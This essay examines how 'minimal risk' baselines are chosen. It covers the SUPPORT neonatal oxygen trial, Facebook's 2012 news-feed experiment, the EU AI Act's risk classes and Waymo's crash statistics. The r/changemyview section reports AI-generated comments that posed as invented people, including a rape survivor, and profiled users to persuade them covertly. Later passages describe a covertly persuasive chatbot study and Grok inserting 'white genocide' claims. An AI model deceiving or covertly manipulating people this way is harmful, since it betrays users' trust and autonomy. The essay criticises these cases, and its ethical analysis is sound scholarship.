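With or without the trial, 8 of the 200 infants die and 8 go blind, so the trial's marginal risk is zero for the group as a whole. But half the infants get a different treatment from the one they would have had, and for 50 of them the risk of death triples. Even before the coin toss, enrolling raises the risk of death from 2% to 4% for a baby whose doctor uses B, and lowers it from 6% to 4% for a baby whose doctor uses A.

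The defenders' argument works in one case, where parents have no idea which treatment their doctor would use and chance decides which doctor they get. As far as those parents can tell, the risk of death is 4% whether or not their baby is in the trial. OHRP allowed for something like this, but thought it extraordinarily unlikely that a hospital's usual practice would match the trial's random assignment. And if somebody at the hospital knows what the doctor would do, it seems odd to rely on the parents not knowing.

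Another possible reply is that a doctor's preference may be little more than a hunch. Many people who commented on OHRP's position pointed out that widely used treatments often rest on clinicians' judgment alone. Replacing a hunch with a coin toss may leave the patient no worse off, as far as anyone can tell. That is a good argument for running the trial but a weaker one for not mentioning the risks, because parents can care about the kind of harm as well as the total. Some would accept a higher risk of blindness for a lower risk of death, and they can't make that choice if they don't know about the risks. SUPPORT's main outcome, like the example, counted a death and a case of severe eye disease equally, which most parents probably wouldn't do.

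The example also assumes that every doctor uses one of the two treatments being tested. Many of SUPPORT's doctors may have aimed for the middle of the range, so the trial would have moved their patients toward one end or the other. If the middle is safer than both ends, moving them raises the average risk too. We can't tell from SUPPORT whether this happened, because it had no third group of infants whose doctors treated them as usual. Adding one would have had a drawback, since OHRP noted that differences are easier to detect between two separate ranges than between one of them and the full range.

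### Infants outside the trial

Without such a group, the obvious substitute is infants who could have joined the trial but didn't. Defenders argued that the enrolled infants had done no worse than these others. This seems like the right comparison if the baseline is what would have happened outside the trial.

But the two groups differed before any treatment began. Carlo and colleagues assessed 3,546 infants, found 3,311 eligible, and enrolled about 40% of those. The parents of 748 infants refused, another 344 infants had no parent or guardian available, and the researchers never asked the parents of 699 more. Such losses are common. Shaikh, Lyle and colleagues reviewed 120 studies in *Eligible Infants Included in Neonatal Clinical Trials and Reasons for Noninclusion* (2024) and found that the results covered only 44.4% of eligible infants.

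The SUPPORT researchers needed written consent before the birth. A woman who arrived about to deliver had little time to read a consent form or to get the steroid injections that doctors give before a premature birth to help the baby's lungs mature. About 96% of the enrolled infants' mothers had received at least some steroids. If fewer mothers of infants who weren't enrolled had received them, the enrolled infants would tend to do better regardless of how the trial affected them. Researchers can adjust for steroid use, but not for unrecorded differences between the groups.

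The comparison between infants inside and outside the trial came from the same 2012 article, in which SUPPORT investigators asked whether the enrolled infants were representative. *Systematic Reviews in Neonatal Respiratory Care* cites the article as a clear demonstration of how serious selection bias can be. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that joining the trial was harmless.

Even a perfectly matched outside group would not fully settle whether the trial was riskier than ordinary care. Across both groups in SUPPORT, 18.0% of the infants died. If the same percentage had died under ordinary care, the trial would have caused no extra deaths overall, but the death rate would still have been higher than ordinary care's in the lower-oxygen group and lower in the higher-oxygen group.

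### How the disputes ended

After the March 2013 finding, many researchers feared that OHRP would make it harder to compare ordinary treatments. OHRP suspended its action against the university in June, promised clear guidance, and held a public meeting in August. It then published its *Draft Guidance on Disclosing Reasonably Foreseeable Risks in Research* (2014).

Under the draft, the risks of an accepted treatment count as risks of the research if the study will change which treatment at least some participants get, and their risks might differ as a result. Researchers must generally tell participants about such a risk if measuring it is one of the study's purposes. This could apply even without randomization, such as when a study puts everyone on the same accepted treatment, but not when a study only records what doctors chose. OHRP gave the example of a childhood cancer that doctors treat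 with either a higher or a lower dose of radiation. The higher dose may cause another cancer later, and the lower dose may fail to cure the first. OHRP considered a trial that assigned children to one of these doses to be above minimal risk, even though both were standard care.

Many commenters wanted doctors to explain the risks of standard care when patients consent to the treatment itself, rather than present them as risks of the research. That could work for surgery, but it would have done little for the parents in SUPPORT, because hospitals don't normally ask for specific consent to an oxygen target.

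The families who sued also lost. Of the three children still in the case on appeal, two had been in the lower group and had neurological problems, and the third had been in the higher group and developed retinopathy but did not permanently lose vision. In March 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against them in *Looney v. Moore*. Judge Carnes (2018) explained that Alabama law requires proof that the defendants' conduct probably caused an injury, but the families' own expert would say only that the trial had significantly increased the risk. Alabama's supreme court had declined to say whether a claim over lack of informed consent also requires an actual injury, so the federal judges had to predict its answer, and they predicted that it would say yes. They did not decide whether the consent forms were adequate.

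This standard of proof is very hard to meet when a trial changes the odds of something that often happens anyway. Taking the death rates in SUPPORT at face value, the lower target accounts for only about a fifth of the deaths in the lower group, even compared with the higher target. For any one of those deaths, the target therefore probably wasn't the cause. To show from figures like these alone that a treatment probably caused a harm, a family would need the risk to have more than doubled compared with the care their own child would have received, which nobody recorded.

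OHRP closed its investigation in May 2025, twelve years after its finding. In its letter to the university, HHS expressed regret for the delay but announced no penalty and did not revisit whether the finding was correct. In spring 2026, OHRP's 2014 guidance was still labeled a draft, and HHS listed no final version. OHRP had promised to take no action over trials with similar designs until the guidance was complete, so that pause has apparently never ended.

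## Undisclosed experiments on Facebook and Reddit users

The parents in SUPPORT knew that their babies were in a study, but hundreds of thousands of Facebook users in 2012 and the members of a Reddit forum in 2024 and 2025 did not know that researchers were experimenting on them. In both cases, someone argued that the risk was small. The defense of the Facebook study relied on what the company was already doing to its users, so Facebook's own practices helped set the everyday-life baseline.

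### A week of altered news feeds

Facebook's News Feed uses an algorithm to select which of their friends' posts people see. From January 11 to 18, 2012, Facebook altered the algorithm for 689,003 users. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the experiment, which tested whether emotions spread between people online. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock worked at universities.

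For one group, the software hid some posts that contained a positive word. Each time a user loaded the feed, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, although it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Another group lost negative posts in the same way, and control groups lost posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about 10 fewer positive words and about 4 more negative words per 10,000. The largest effect in the study was tiny, at 0.02 standard deviations.

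Kramer and colleagues held that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they signed up. No university board assessed the risk, because Cornell's IRB decided that its program did not cover an experiment Facebook had run for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. He was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

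### The feed as its own baseline

Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the article for the journal, had worried about it too. She said she was reassured to hear that a local board had approved the study, apparently because Facebook "manipulates people's News Feeds all the time" (quoted in Gelman, 2014). She was mistaken about the approval, but the bioethicist Michelle Meyer thought it was a good reason.

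Meyer, in *How an IRB Could Have Legitimately Approved the Facebook Experiment*, started from the daily-life comparison in the federal definition of minimal risk. A Facebook user's daily life includes a feed that the company constantly adjusts. Meyer argued that unless the study's adjustment was significantly riskier than the others, it exposed users to no more risk than they already faced, so its risk was minimal. She added that charities and health campaigns also play on people's emotions every day. In a later post, Meyer (2014) wrote that people should focus on the marginal risk a study imposes on users. The everyday-life and non-deployment baselines are the same here, since both are the feed users would have seen anyway.

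Meyer didn't think this excused everything. In her view, the researchers should have told users something about the study, let them decline, and informed them afterwards.

Meyer acknowledged a gap in her argument. Outsiders don't know all the ways Facebook adjusts the feed, or what most of the adjustments do, so only the company could check whether hiding cheerful posts was riskier than its usual changes. She did know of one change, from 2010, that had affected the voting behavior of millions of people. She suggested that it perhaps shouldn't count as part of daily life, because it may itself have been research. That seems right, but it isn't clear how much of the baseline would be left if boards excluded every test a technology company runs.

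The more basic objection is that a company can't create an everyday risk and then cite it as the baseline. Meyer called this "bootstrapping." Once businesses make manipulation common, the level of manipulation that counts as minimal risk rises. Facebook can change its feed without an ethics board's permission, and each change becomes part of the daily life against which a later study's risks are judged. Baltimore's landlords would have had the same problem if they had run the lead-paint study themselves and defended it by citing the condition of their own houses.

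Meyer thought there was "something to that lament", but also something to the opposite view, that companies can do these things at will and obstacles appear only when somebody tries to study the effects and publish them. If boards held academics to a stricter standard, the public might never find out what the companies were doing. According to *Special Report*, she later warned in *Nature*, with the support of 33 academics, that the outcry could discourage valuable research.

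This is a good argument for letting independent researchers study what Facebook does anyway, since such a study adds little or no risk. It is a weaker defense of an experiment that Facebook ran itself, using a change it might never have made otherwise. A board can also count the knowledge gained as a benefit without understating the risk. To prevent bootstrapping, a board could leave the company's own practices out of the baseline or set the baseline at a date before those practices began.

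### The Facebook study and life offline

Meyer may not have needed the disputed baseline. The Incidental Economist's *The Facebook study was ethical. But is Facebook itself ethical?* compares the experiment with ordinary events, such as hearing that a car has injured a friend's dog. Such news presumably affects most people far more than a slightly gloomier feed does. Even if daily life means life offline, the average user's risk still looks minimal.

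However, a board has to make this judgment before the experiment, and Levine objected in *What the Facebook mood experiment says about current research ethics* that nobody could have known then that the effect would be so small. The average may also hide rare but serious harm. Critics in *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* raised the possibility that a bleaker feed could push someone who was already depressed into a crisis, and that some of the users were teenagers. About 155,000 people were in the group that saw fewer positive posts. If the change had seriously harmed 1 in 10,000 of them (an invented figure), about 15 people would have been harmed, and the average number of positive words would hardly have changed.

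Much of the anger had little to do with harm. The statistician Thomas Lumley, whom Gelman quotes, thought the open ethical question was whether people believed that Facebook's terms of service allowed this sort of experiment. He suggested a survey to find out, and bet that the answer would be no. The minimal-risk definition doesn't cover that question, but the Common Rule separately requires that a waiver of consent not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.

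### Invented people on r/changemyview

The Reddit forum r/changemyview has almost 4 million members. They post opinions, invite counterarguments, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich posted such comments from more than 30 accounts.

The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. In the "personalization" condition, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers said they had reviewed every generated comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

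In many of the comments, the AI posed as a person who didn't exist. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) listed identities that included a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed an archive of 1,532 comments that the moderators released with Reddit's authorization, and found that the AI claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity in 42.9% of them. The counts vary between sources. The draft mentions 1,061 posts that received a comment, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments.

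The researchers measured persuasion by the share of comments that earned a delta. That share was 18% with personalization, 17% without it, and 9% for a model trained to match the forum's style, compared with 3% for human commenters. These rates come from only 478 observations, because the team discarded posts that users later deleted. The gap between 18% and 17% was well within the margin of error, so profiling users, arguably the most intrusive part of the experiment, had no clear effect on persuasion.

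The university's ethics committee had reviewed four planned studies in April 2024 and considered this one "exceptionally challenging", according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. The researchers broke the forum's rules and told nobody until they had finished. The moderators reported that the team had switched from the values-based arguments in its original plan to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

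The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to apologize publicly, strengthen its oversight, and advise against publication. The university replied that it had investigated and had formally warned the principal investigator. It saw no case for suppressing the results, because the project gave important insights and "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal", but it didn't say what it was comparing the risks with.

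After the moderators told the forum about the experiment in April 2025, the researchers apologized and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The university later told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that the researchers were responsible.

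### Was the risk minimal?

The US definition didn't bind a Swiss committee, but it is a useful test here. If daily life means ordinary internet use, much of the experiment probably counts as minimal risk. Strangers online often lie about who they are, and people who post on r/changemyview are asking for counterarguments. At least one of the AI's comments was also on a trivial topic, defending the seasoning of Costco's chicken.

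At least one US board has accepted a version of this reasoning. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, used 12 human-looking bots with invented names and party loyalties to correct Twitter users who had shared false political stories. MIT's board waived consent. The researchers said that the study posed no more than minimal risk, and that people are often misinformed about who runs a Twitter account anyway. They never told the users about the experiment, partly because they thought a public message would violate the users' privacy. Their corrections were accurate, however, unlike a made-up account of surviving rape.

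The baseline also depends on whose internet use the board considers. Members of r/changemyview had chosen a forum that bans undisclosed AI, and the moderators called it "a decidedly human space". The participant-relative standard, usually the looser one, might therefore allow less risk here than a comparison with the average internet user. However, nobody knows how many other bots were on the forum. The draft reports that no user suspected the researchers' accounts, while Reddit told Research Live that it had already identified most of them (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

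If daily life means life offline, the worst comments exceed minimal risk. The equivalent would be a stranger who looks up a hundred things you have said, works out your age and politics, and then pretends to be a rape survivor to change your mind about sexual violence. People do meet con artists offline, but not on an ordinary day. The comment about chicken would count as minimal risk under either baseline. A board that classified the whole experiment by its most dangerous foreseeable comments would have rejected the "minimal" label, while a board that went by the typical comment might have accepted it.

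Neither comparison captures harm to the community, which the moderators emphasized most. Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. That loss of trust affects people who never received an AI comment. The waiver rule covers only risk to the study's participants, so a board could follow it correctly and still miss this harm.

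### Has AI persuasion become ordinary?

A large experiment suggests that widespread use of chatbots does not make being persuaded by them part of daily life, though a researcher might argue that it does. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. With some participants, it covertly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

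After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of these participants. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but the share was still only 60% by the end. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes in a separate group by 0.36.

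A study that assigns people to a persuasive conversation therefore exposes them to something that ordinary chatbot use mostly doesn't. The Reddit experiment did the same, since every comment was an attempt to persuade. The evidence covers one political issue, and chatbots may well have more influence on subjects people raise themselves, such as their health. A shift in attitude also isn't necessarily harmful.

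Companies can also change what is ordinary. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Most people would call that a malfunction or an abuse, but if a company kept it up long enough, such claims would become part of users' daily lives. A board that took current chatbot use as its baseline could then approve an experiment that did the same thing.

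### How review boards treat chatbot studies

There doesn't seem to be official guidance for review boards on this kind of research, so the best evidence is what researchers report about their own approvals. Boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the covert persuasion experiment exempt. MIT's board also exempted the studies in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). An exemption means that a study falls into a category to which most of the Common Rule's requirements don't apply, which isn't strictly a finding of minimal risk.

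The MIT studies had safeguards that the Reddit experiment lacked. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, agreed to take part after being warned that the information might be inaccurate, and received corrections before they left if the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory. An Oxford committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the research in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where participants consented but didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

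For less contentious studies, the baseline is often a stock phrase. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports no risks "beyond ordinary computer use". That is reasonable for a simple exercise in cooperating with an AI. But ordinary computer use now includes a great deal of manipulation, so the same phrase could cover much riskier studies. Participants who have consented can at least judge whether the comparison is fair, while those who haven't depend on the board's choice of baseline for much of their protection.

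Another option is to ask the people concerned what they consider ordinary, as Lumley suggested for Facebook. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics*, a 2025 proposal for social media experiments, recommends involving users in these decisions. The moderators of r/changemyview had worked with researchers before and said that they were happy to help those who approached them first, but that they would have refused the Zurich team if it had asked.

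## The minimal-risk class in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be classed as minimal-risk without anyone comparing its risk with anything else. Review boards do make a comparison before they call a study's risk minimal, even if they only use a stock phrase.

In its explanation of the Act, the European Commission calls the lowest class "minimal or no risk". The Act has no specific rules for this class, which includes the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU. The phrase "minimal risk" isn't in the Act's articles. The class consists of the systems not covered by the articles that ban some practices, set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, or require some other systems to disclose that they are AI or label what they generate.

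| Class | How a system enters it | Example | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | The Act bans the practice | Social scoring | February 2025; some bans from December 2026 |
| High-risk, by use | Annex III of the Act lists the use | Filtering job applications | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, by product | It is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check | AI in some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
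| Transparency only | It talks to people or generates content | Chatbots | August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | None of the above | Spam filters | No specific rules |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, set the dates for high-risk systems when it amended the Act in July 2026. The rules for listed uses were due to apply that August, but the technical standards and many national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For now, barely more of the Act's duties apply to a program that ranks job applicants than to a spam filter.

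A system's class depends mainly on what its *provider*, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, intends it to do. Classifying it doesn't require measuring how often it harms people. Disclaimers and narrow descriptions aren't a reliable way to avoid the high-risk class, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*. For AI built into products, the consequences of failure also matter. Under the Omnibus, a component whose failure would endanger health or safety counts as a safety component, even if the provider intended it only for convenience.

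### The exception in Article 6(3)

A system can have a use listed in Annex III and still avoid the high-risk class. Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applicants' CVs and copies their education and past jobs into a table. Annex III lists recruitment, including the analysis and filtering of applications, so the tool is high-risk by default.

Article 6(3) lets the provider declare that a listed system poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the system must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The CV tool turns unstructured data into structured data, which the law firm Freshfields gives as an example of a narrow procedural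 task.

The provider must also check for profiling, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Copying the dates of someone's last job isn't profiling, but using them to score the person's reliability would be. If the tool only copies, the provider documents its reasoning and registers the tool in an EU database. The tool then counts as minimal-risk in the Commission's terms, and the provider can sell it without meeting the high-risk requirements.

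The exception would no longer apply if the company added software that ranks applicants using the table, because the combined system would materially influence who gets the job. Having a recruiter approve each ranking wouldn't restore the exception. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines as stating that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk.

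The tool's error rate doesn't directly affect this classification. If the tool omits the degree of one applicant in 200 and a recruiter rejects everyone without a degree, those applicants lose a job opportunity because of an error in a "procedural" task. Article 6(3) refers to whether a system materially influences the outcome of a decision. This suggests a non-deployment baseline, which would mean asking whether the decision would have been the same without the tool, but Article 6 doesn't require the provider to test this. Since the Omnibus, the provider no longer has to put a summary of its reasons in the database, though national authorities can still request the full assessment.

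### "Acceptable" risk in Article 9

Providers of high-risk systems have to decide how much risk is too much. Article 9 requires them to manage risks until the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after their safety measures, is "judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't give a number or a baseline for making that judgment.

The EU institutions disagreed about how far providers should have to reduce risks. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required them to do so "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces this phrase to EU rules on medical devices, which add that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance of benefits and risks. The proposal left out that qualification.

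The Commission had interpreted the phrase strictly before. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that let medical device makers weigh the cost of a safety measure, and the standard's European version then ruled out economic considerations. Organizations that certify devices reported that it had become unclear when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost calculations in a separate document.

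Suppose another year of testing would cut a hiring tool's wrongful rejections from 20 to 19 per 10,000 applicants. On the strict view, the provider must do the testing. If the provider only has to do what is reasonable, it may stop when the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's version, which required a *reasonable* judgment that the remaining risk was acceptable. They argued that companies, unable to follow the strict rule literally, stop at some arbitrary point and hide their reasons. But a company that weighs its own costs against other people's risks has a conflict of interest. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also wanted regulators and affected people to have a say.

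The final Act is a compromise that covers only risks a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and requires the provider to reduce them as far as is "technically feasible". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads this as the British ALARP principle, under which a provider can stop once further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. This reading seems generous, since a measure can be technically feasible even if it is ruinously expensive.

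British nuclear operators apply ALARP below HSE's fixed upper limit. Teichmann treats the Act's bans as the equivalent of that limit, but most of the bans prohibit kinds of use, so the provider of a permitted system can't use them to determine when its error rate is too high.

### "Appropriate" accuracy in Article 15

Article 15 has a similar gap. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", where accuracy means how well they do their job in general. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (April 2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues found no adopted standards, guidelines or case law explaining what level is appropriate. A European standard is in preparation, but they expect it to deal mostly with procedure.

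One example is an app that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". If 2 in every 1,000 people tested have melanoma, a program that always answers "no" is also 99.8% accurate, but it misses every case. The provider therefore has to decide how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to send a healthy person to a dermatologist before it can determine how good the app needs to be.

A human-performance baseline could mean the average person doing the task or the best one, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the choice depends on the system's role. If an app replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, it should outperform dermatologists. If it supplements visits to a general practitioner, it may be useful even if it is less accurate than a dermatologist, because most of those patients wouldn't otherwise have seen one. The first case uses a human-performance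 baseline, and the second uses something closer to a non-deployment baseline. An entirely new procedure may have no existing equivalent to compare it with, so the provider has to decide directly which harms are acceptable.

In most cases the provider makes these choices and certifies its own compliance. It must at least document which accuracy measures it used, why they suit the system, and how accurate the system is for particular groups of people.

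### Evaluating tenders without right answers

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, the January 2026 study of bids for government contracts, had no right answers to check against, so it compared AI-human pairs of reviewers with human pairs. The researchers gave the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the bid and the scoring rules. They didn't train it on past decisions because doing so could have inflated its agreement with the human reviewer.

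Pairs of humans were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases and AI-human pairs in 2.8%. The study reports the difference as "−0.2%", but it is 0.2 percentage points, or about 7% fewer inconsistencies for the AI-human pairs. On 200 cases, however, 0.2 percentage points is less than half a case. If each pair judged each case once, chance could easily produce a gap of three points in either direction.

The study also set a limit of 5%, which its formula applies to the difference in inconsistency rates between the two kinds of pair. That would make it a *non-inferiority margin*, a limit fixed in advance on how much worse than the comparison a new method may be. With a margin of five points, the AI-human pairs could have been inconsistent in 8% of cases and still passed. The researchers instead compared the limit with the AI-human rate itself, 2.8%, which is an absolute test that doesn't involve the human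 pairs. The system passes either way, but a provider should know which test it is using before it sees the results.

A bigger problem is that two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Suppose each makes the wrong yes-or-no decision on 10% of bids. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of bids, which someone can then recheck, and they are both wrong on only 1%. If they always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the errors on all 10% go unnoticed.

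Consistency still matters because it is unfair to bidders if a bid's score depends on who reads it, and a sudden rise in disagreement may mean something has broken. But the study's conclusion that the system "can be safely adopted" also needs evidence about errors. Since the cases were synthetic, the researchers could have given some bids known faults, such as a missing mandatory document, and counted how many each pair caught.

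In the EU, a provider probably wouldn't need any of this evidence. Annex III doesn't list public procurement, so a system that scores companies' bids would normally be in the minimal-risk class, however large the contracts.

### Should an authority set the failure rate?

Another April 2026 paper, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), proposes that a public authority, rather than the provider, set and publish an acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system, along with the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. A statistical test then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is within the limit. The limit is on absolute risk, and the provider can't adjust it after seeing the results.

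They take their standard from aviation, where the most safety-critical functions may fail no more than once in a billion hours. As an illustration, they apply the same limit to an automatic braking system that has to recognize pedestrians, but they report no measured results. The test takes images that the system has already classified correctly, disturbs them with effects such as glare or scratches, and estimates how often the system then misclassifies them. In the EU, separate vehicle rules would mostly govern such a braking system.

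The illustration shows how difficult such a strict limit would be to verify. Levy and Perl suggest using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples the test needs. For a limit of one in a billion and 99% confidence, even if the measured failure rate is zero, it gives:

n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million images per second, that would take about 73,000 years. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would need only about 2.3 million samples. The units also differ, since the limit is per hour of driving and the test measures failures per disturbed image. The test starts from images the system got right, so it doesn't count the pedestrians the system misses in ordinary conditions.

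Despite these problems, the basic proposal would work with looser limits and a more direct test. Deciding how the authority should choose its number is harder. Levy and Perl say that this needs a legitimate public process but don't specify one. Even HSE based its fixed limits on a baseline, and an AI authority probably would too. The authority would also need a way to address harms such as discrimination, which Levy and Perl's test doesn't cover.

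### Use as a substitute for risk

Because these measurements are so hard, there is a good case for sorting systems by use. A provider can work out its product's class before it has any users, and a regulator can check the answer without running tests. Providers also can't get a lower-risk class by picking a flattering baseline. Teichmann adds that leaving most AI alone saves enforcement resources for the systems that matter most. Minimal-risk systems can still be subject to other laws, such as general product-safety rules, which apply to products outside the high-risk class.

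The Act classifies systems by use, which is only a rough guide to how much harm they do. A well-tested hiring tool that is fairer than human recruiters is in the same class as a carelessly built one. Ranking social media posts isn't on the high-risk list, so Facebook's News Feed, which ranks posts for hundreds of millions of people, would generally count as minimal risk under the Act unless it used banned forms of manipulation. (Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers the largest platforms.) Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who object that the classes are inflexible and that lobbying produced broad exemptions in Article 6(3). *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also questions whether the Act's separate regime for general-purpose models, which now has its own code of practice, fits a risk-based approach.

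The Commission can correct some of these mistakes by adding uses to Annex III. Under Article 7, a new use must be in an area the annex already covers and pose a risk at least as great as that of the systems already listed. The baseline for entering the high-risk class is therefore the risk posed by the systems legislators listed first. To apply it, the Commission needs evidence of harm from unlisted systems. But the Act's duties to monitor systems after sale and report serious incidents fall on providers of high-risk systems, so much of the evidence that a "minimal-risk" system is dangerous would have to come from journalists, researchers or the people it has harmed.

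## Waymo's crash record against human drivers

Companies that run self-driving cars in the United States have to report their crashes to the federal government, so researchers know far more about the harm these cars do than about the harm most AI systems do. The largest operator is Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. Its crashes per mile can't be compared directly with those of human drivers, because people and robotaxis don't report the same crashes or drive on the same streets, and many robotaxis are empty. Researchers have to decide how to handle each of these differences, and some of their decisions change the result a lot.

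The main independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same urban areas. Their baseline is the average across all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones.

### From crash reports to a crash rate

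Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies often file several reports about one crash, so these covered only 977 incidents. The researchers dropped incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a gate arm hitting a car. They also dropped two incidents because the accounts were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

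At the time, self-driving car companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 in damage, and often don't report even those. The researchers therefore read each incident's written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They kept the 80 incidents they marked "yes" and the 79 they marked "maybe". An airbag deployment always counted as "yes", but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually wasn't enough on its own.

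A tow wasn't enough to show that a crash was serious either. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses a larger set of the same federal reports and finds that only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes, about five times as many as those in which the other vehicle was towed. Companies have to retrieve a car that can't resume driving by itself, even if it is barely damaged. Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash would therefore make robotaxis look worse than they are.

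Of the remaining crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which came to 49.957 million miles over the period. Its competitors publish little or nothing, so nobody can calculate their crash rates this way.

For the human side, Teoh and colleagues took police records and federal mileage estimates for the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, in the years when Waymo drove there. They left out freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time. The calculation is then simple:

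Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 49.957 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 crashes ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

Both lines count vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes instead of 64.

The result depends heavily on which incidents count. Using the study's own numbers, the options are:

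| Waymo driverless incidents included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2021–2024 incidents left after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the study's choice) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The comparison in the first row is unfair because it counts all of Waymo's reported crashes, down to scraped bumpers, but only police-reported crashes by human drivers. But anyone who divides Waymo's reports by its mileage and looks up the police figures will make the same comparison.

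Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had been wrong about 139 of the 308 driverless incidents they coded "no". As a check, they looked at how often the federal data mentioned police involvement, and found it in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. They took this as a sign that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes against the companies. That doesn't quite follow, because the percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 total incidents, somewhat more than the 159 they kept. However, police may also come to a minor bump because a robotaxi is blocking the road.

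Jang repeated the exercise by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, apply a written version of the reasonable-person test. The model classified 26.8% of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose by the same proportion, it would be about 79, and the crash rate would be 61% lower than the human rate instead of 68% lower.

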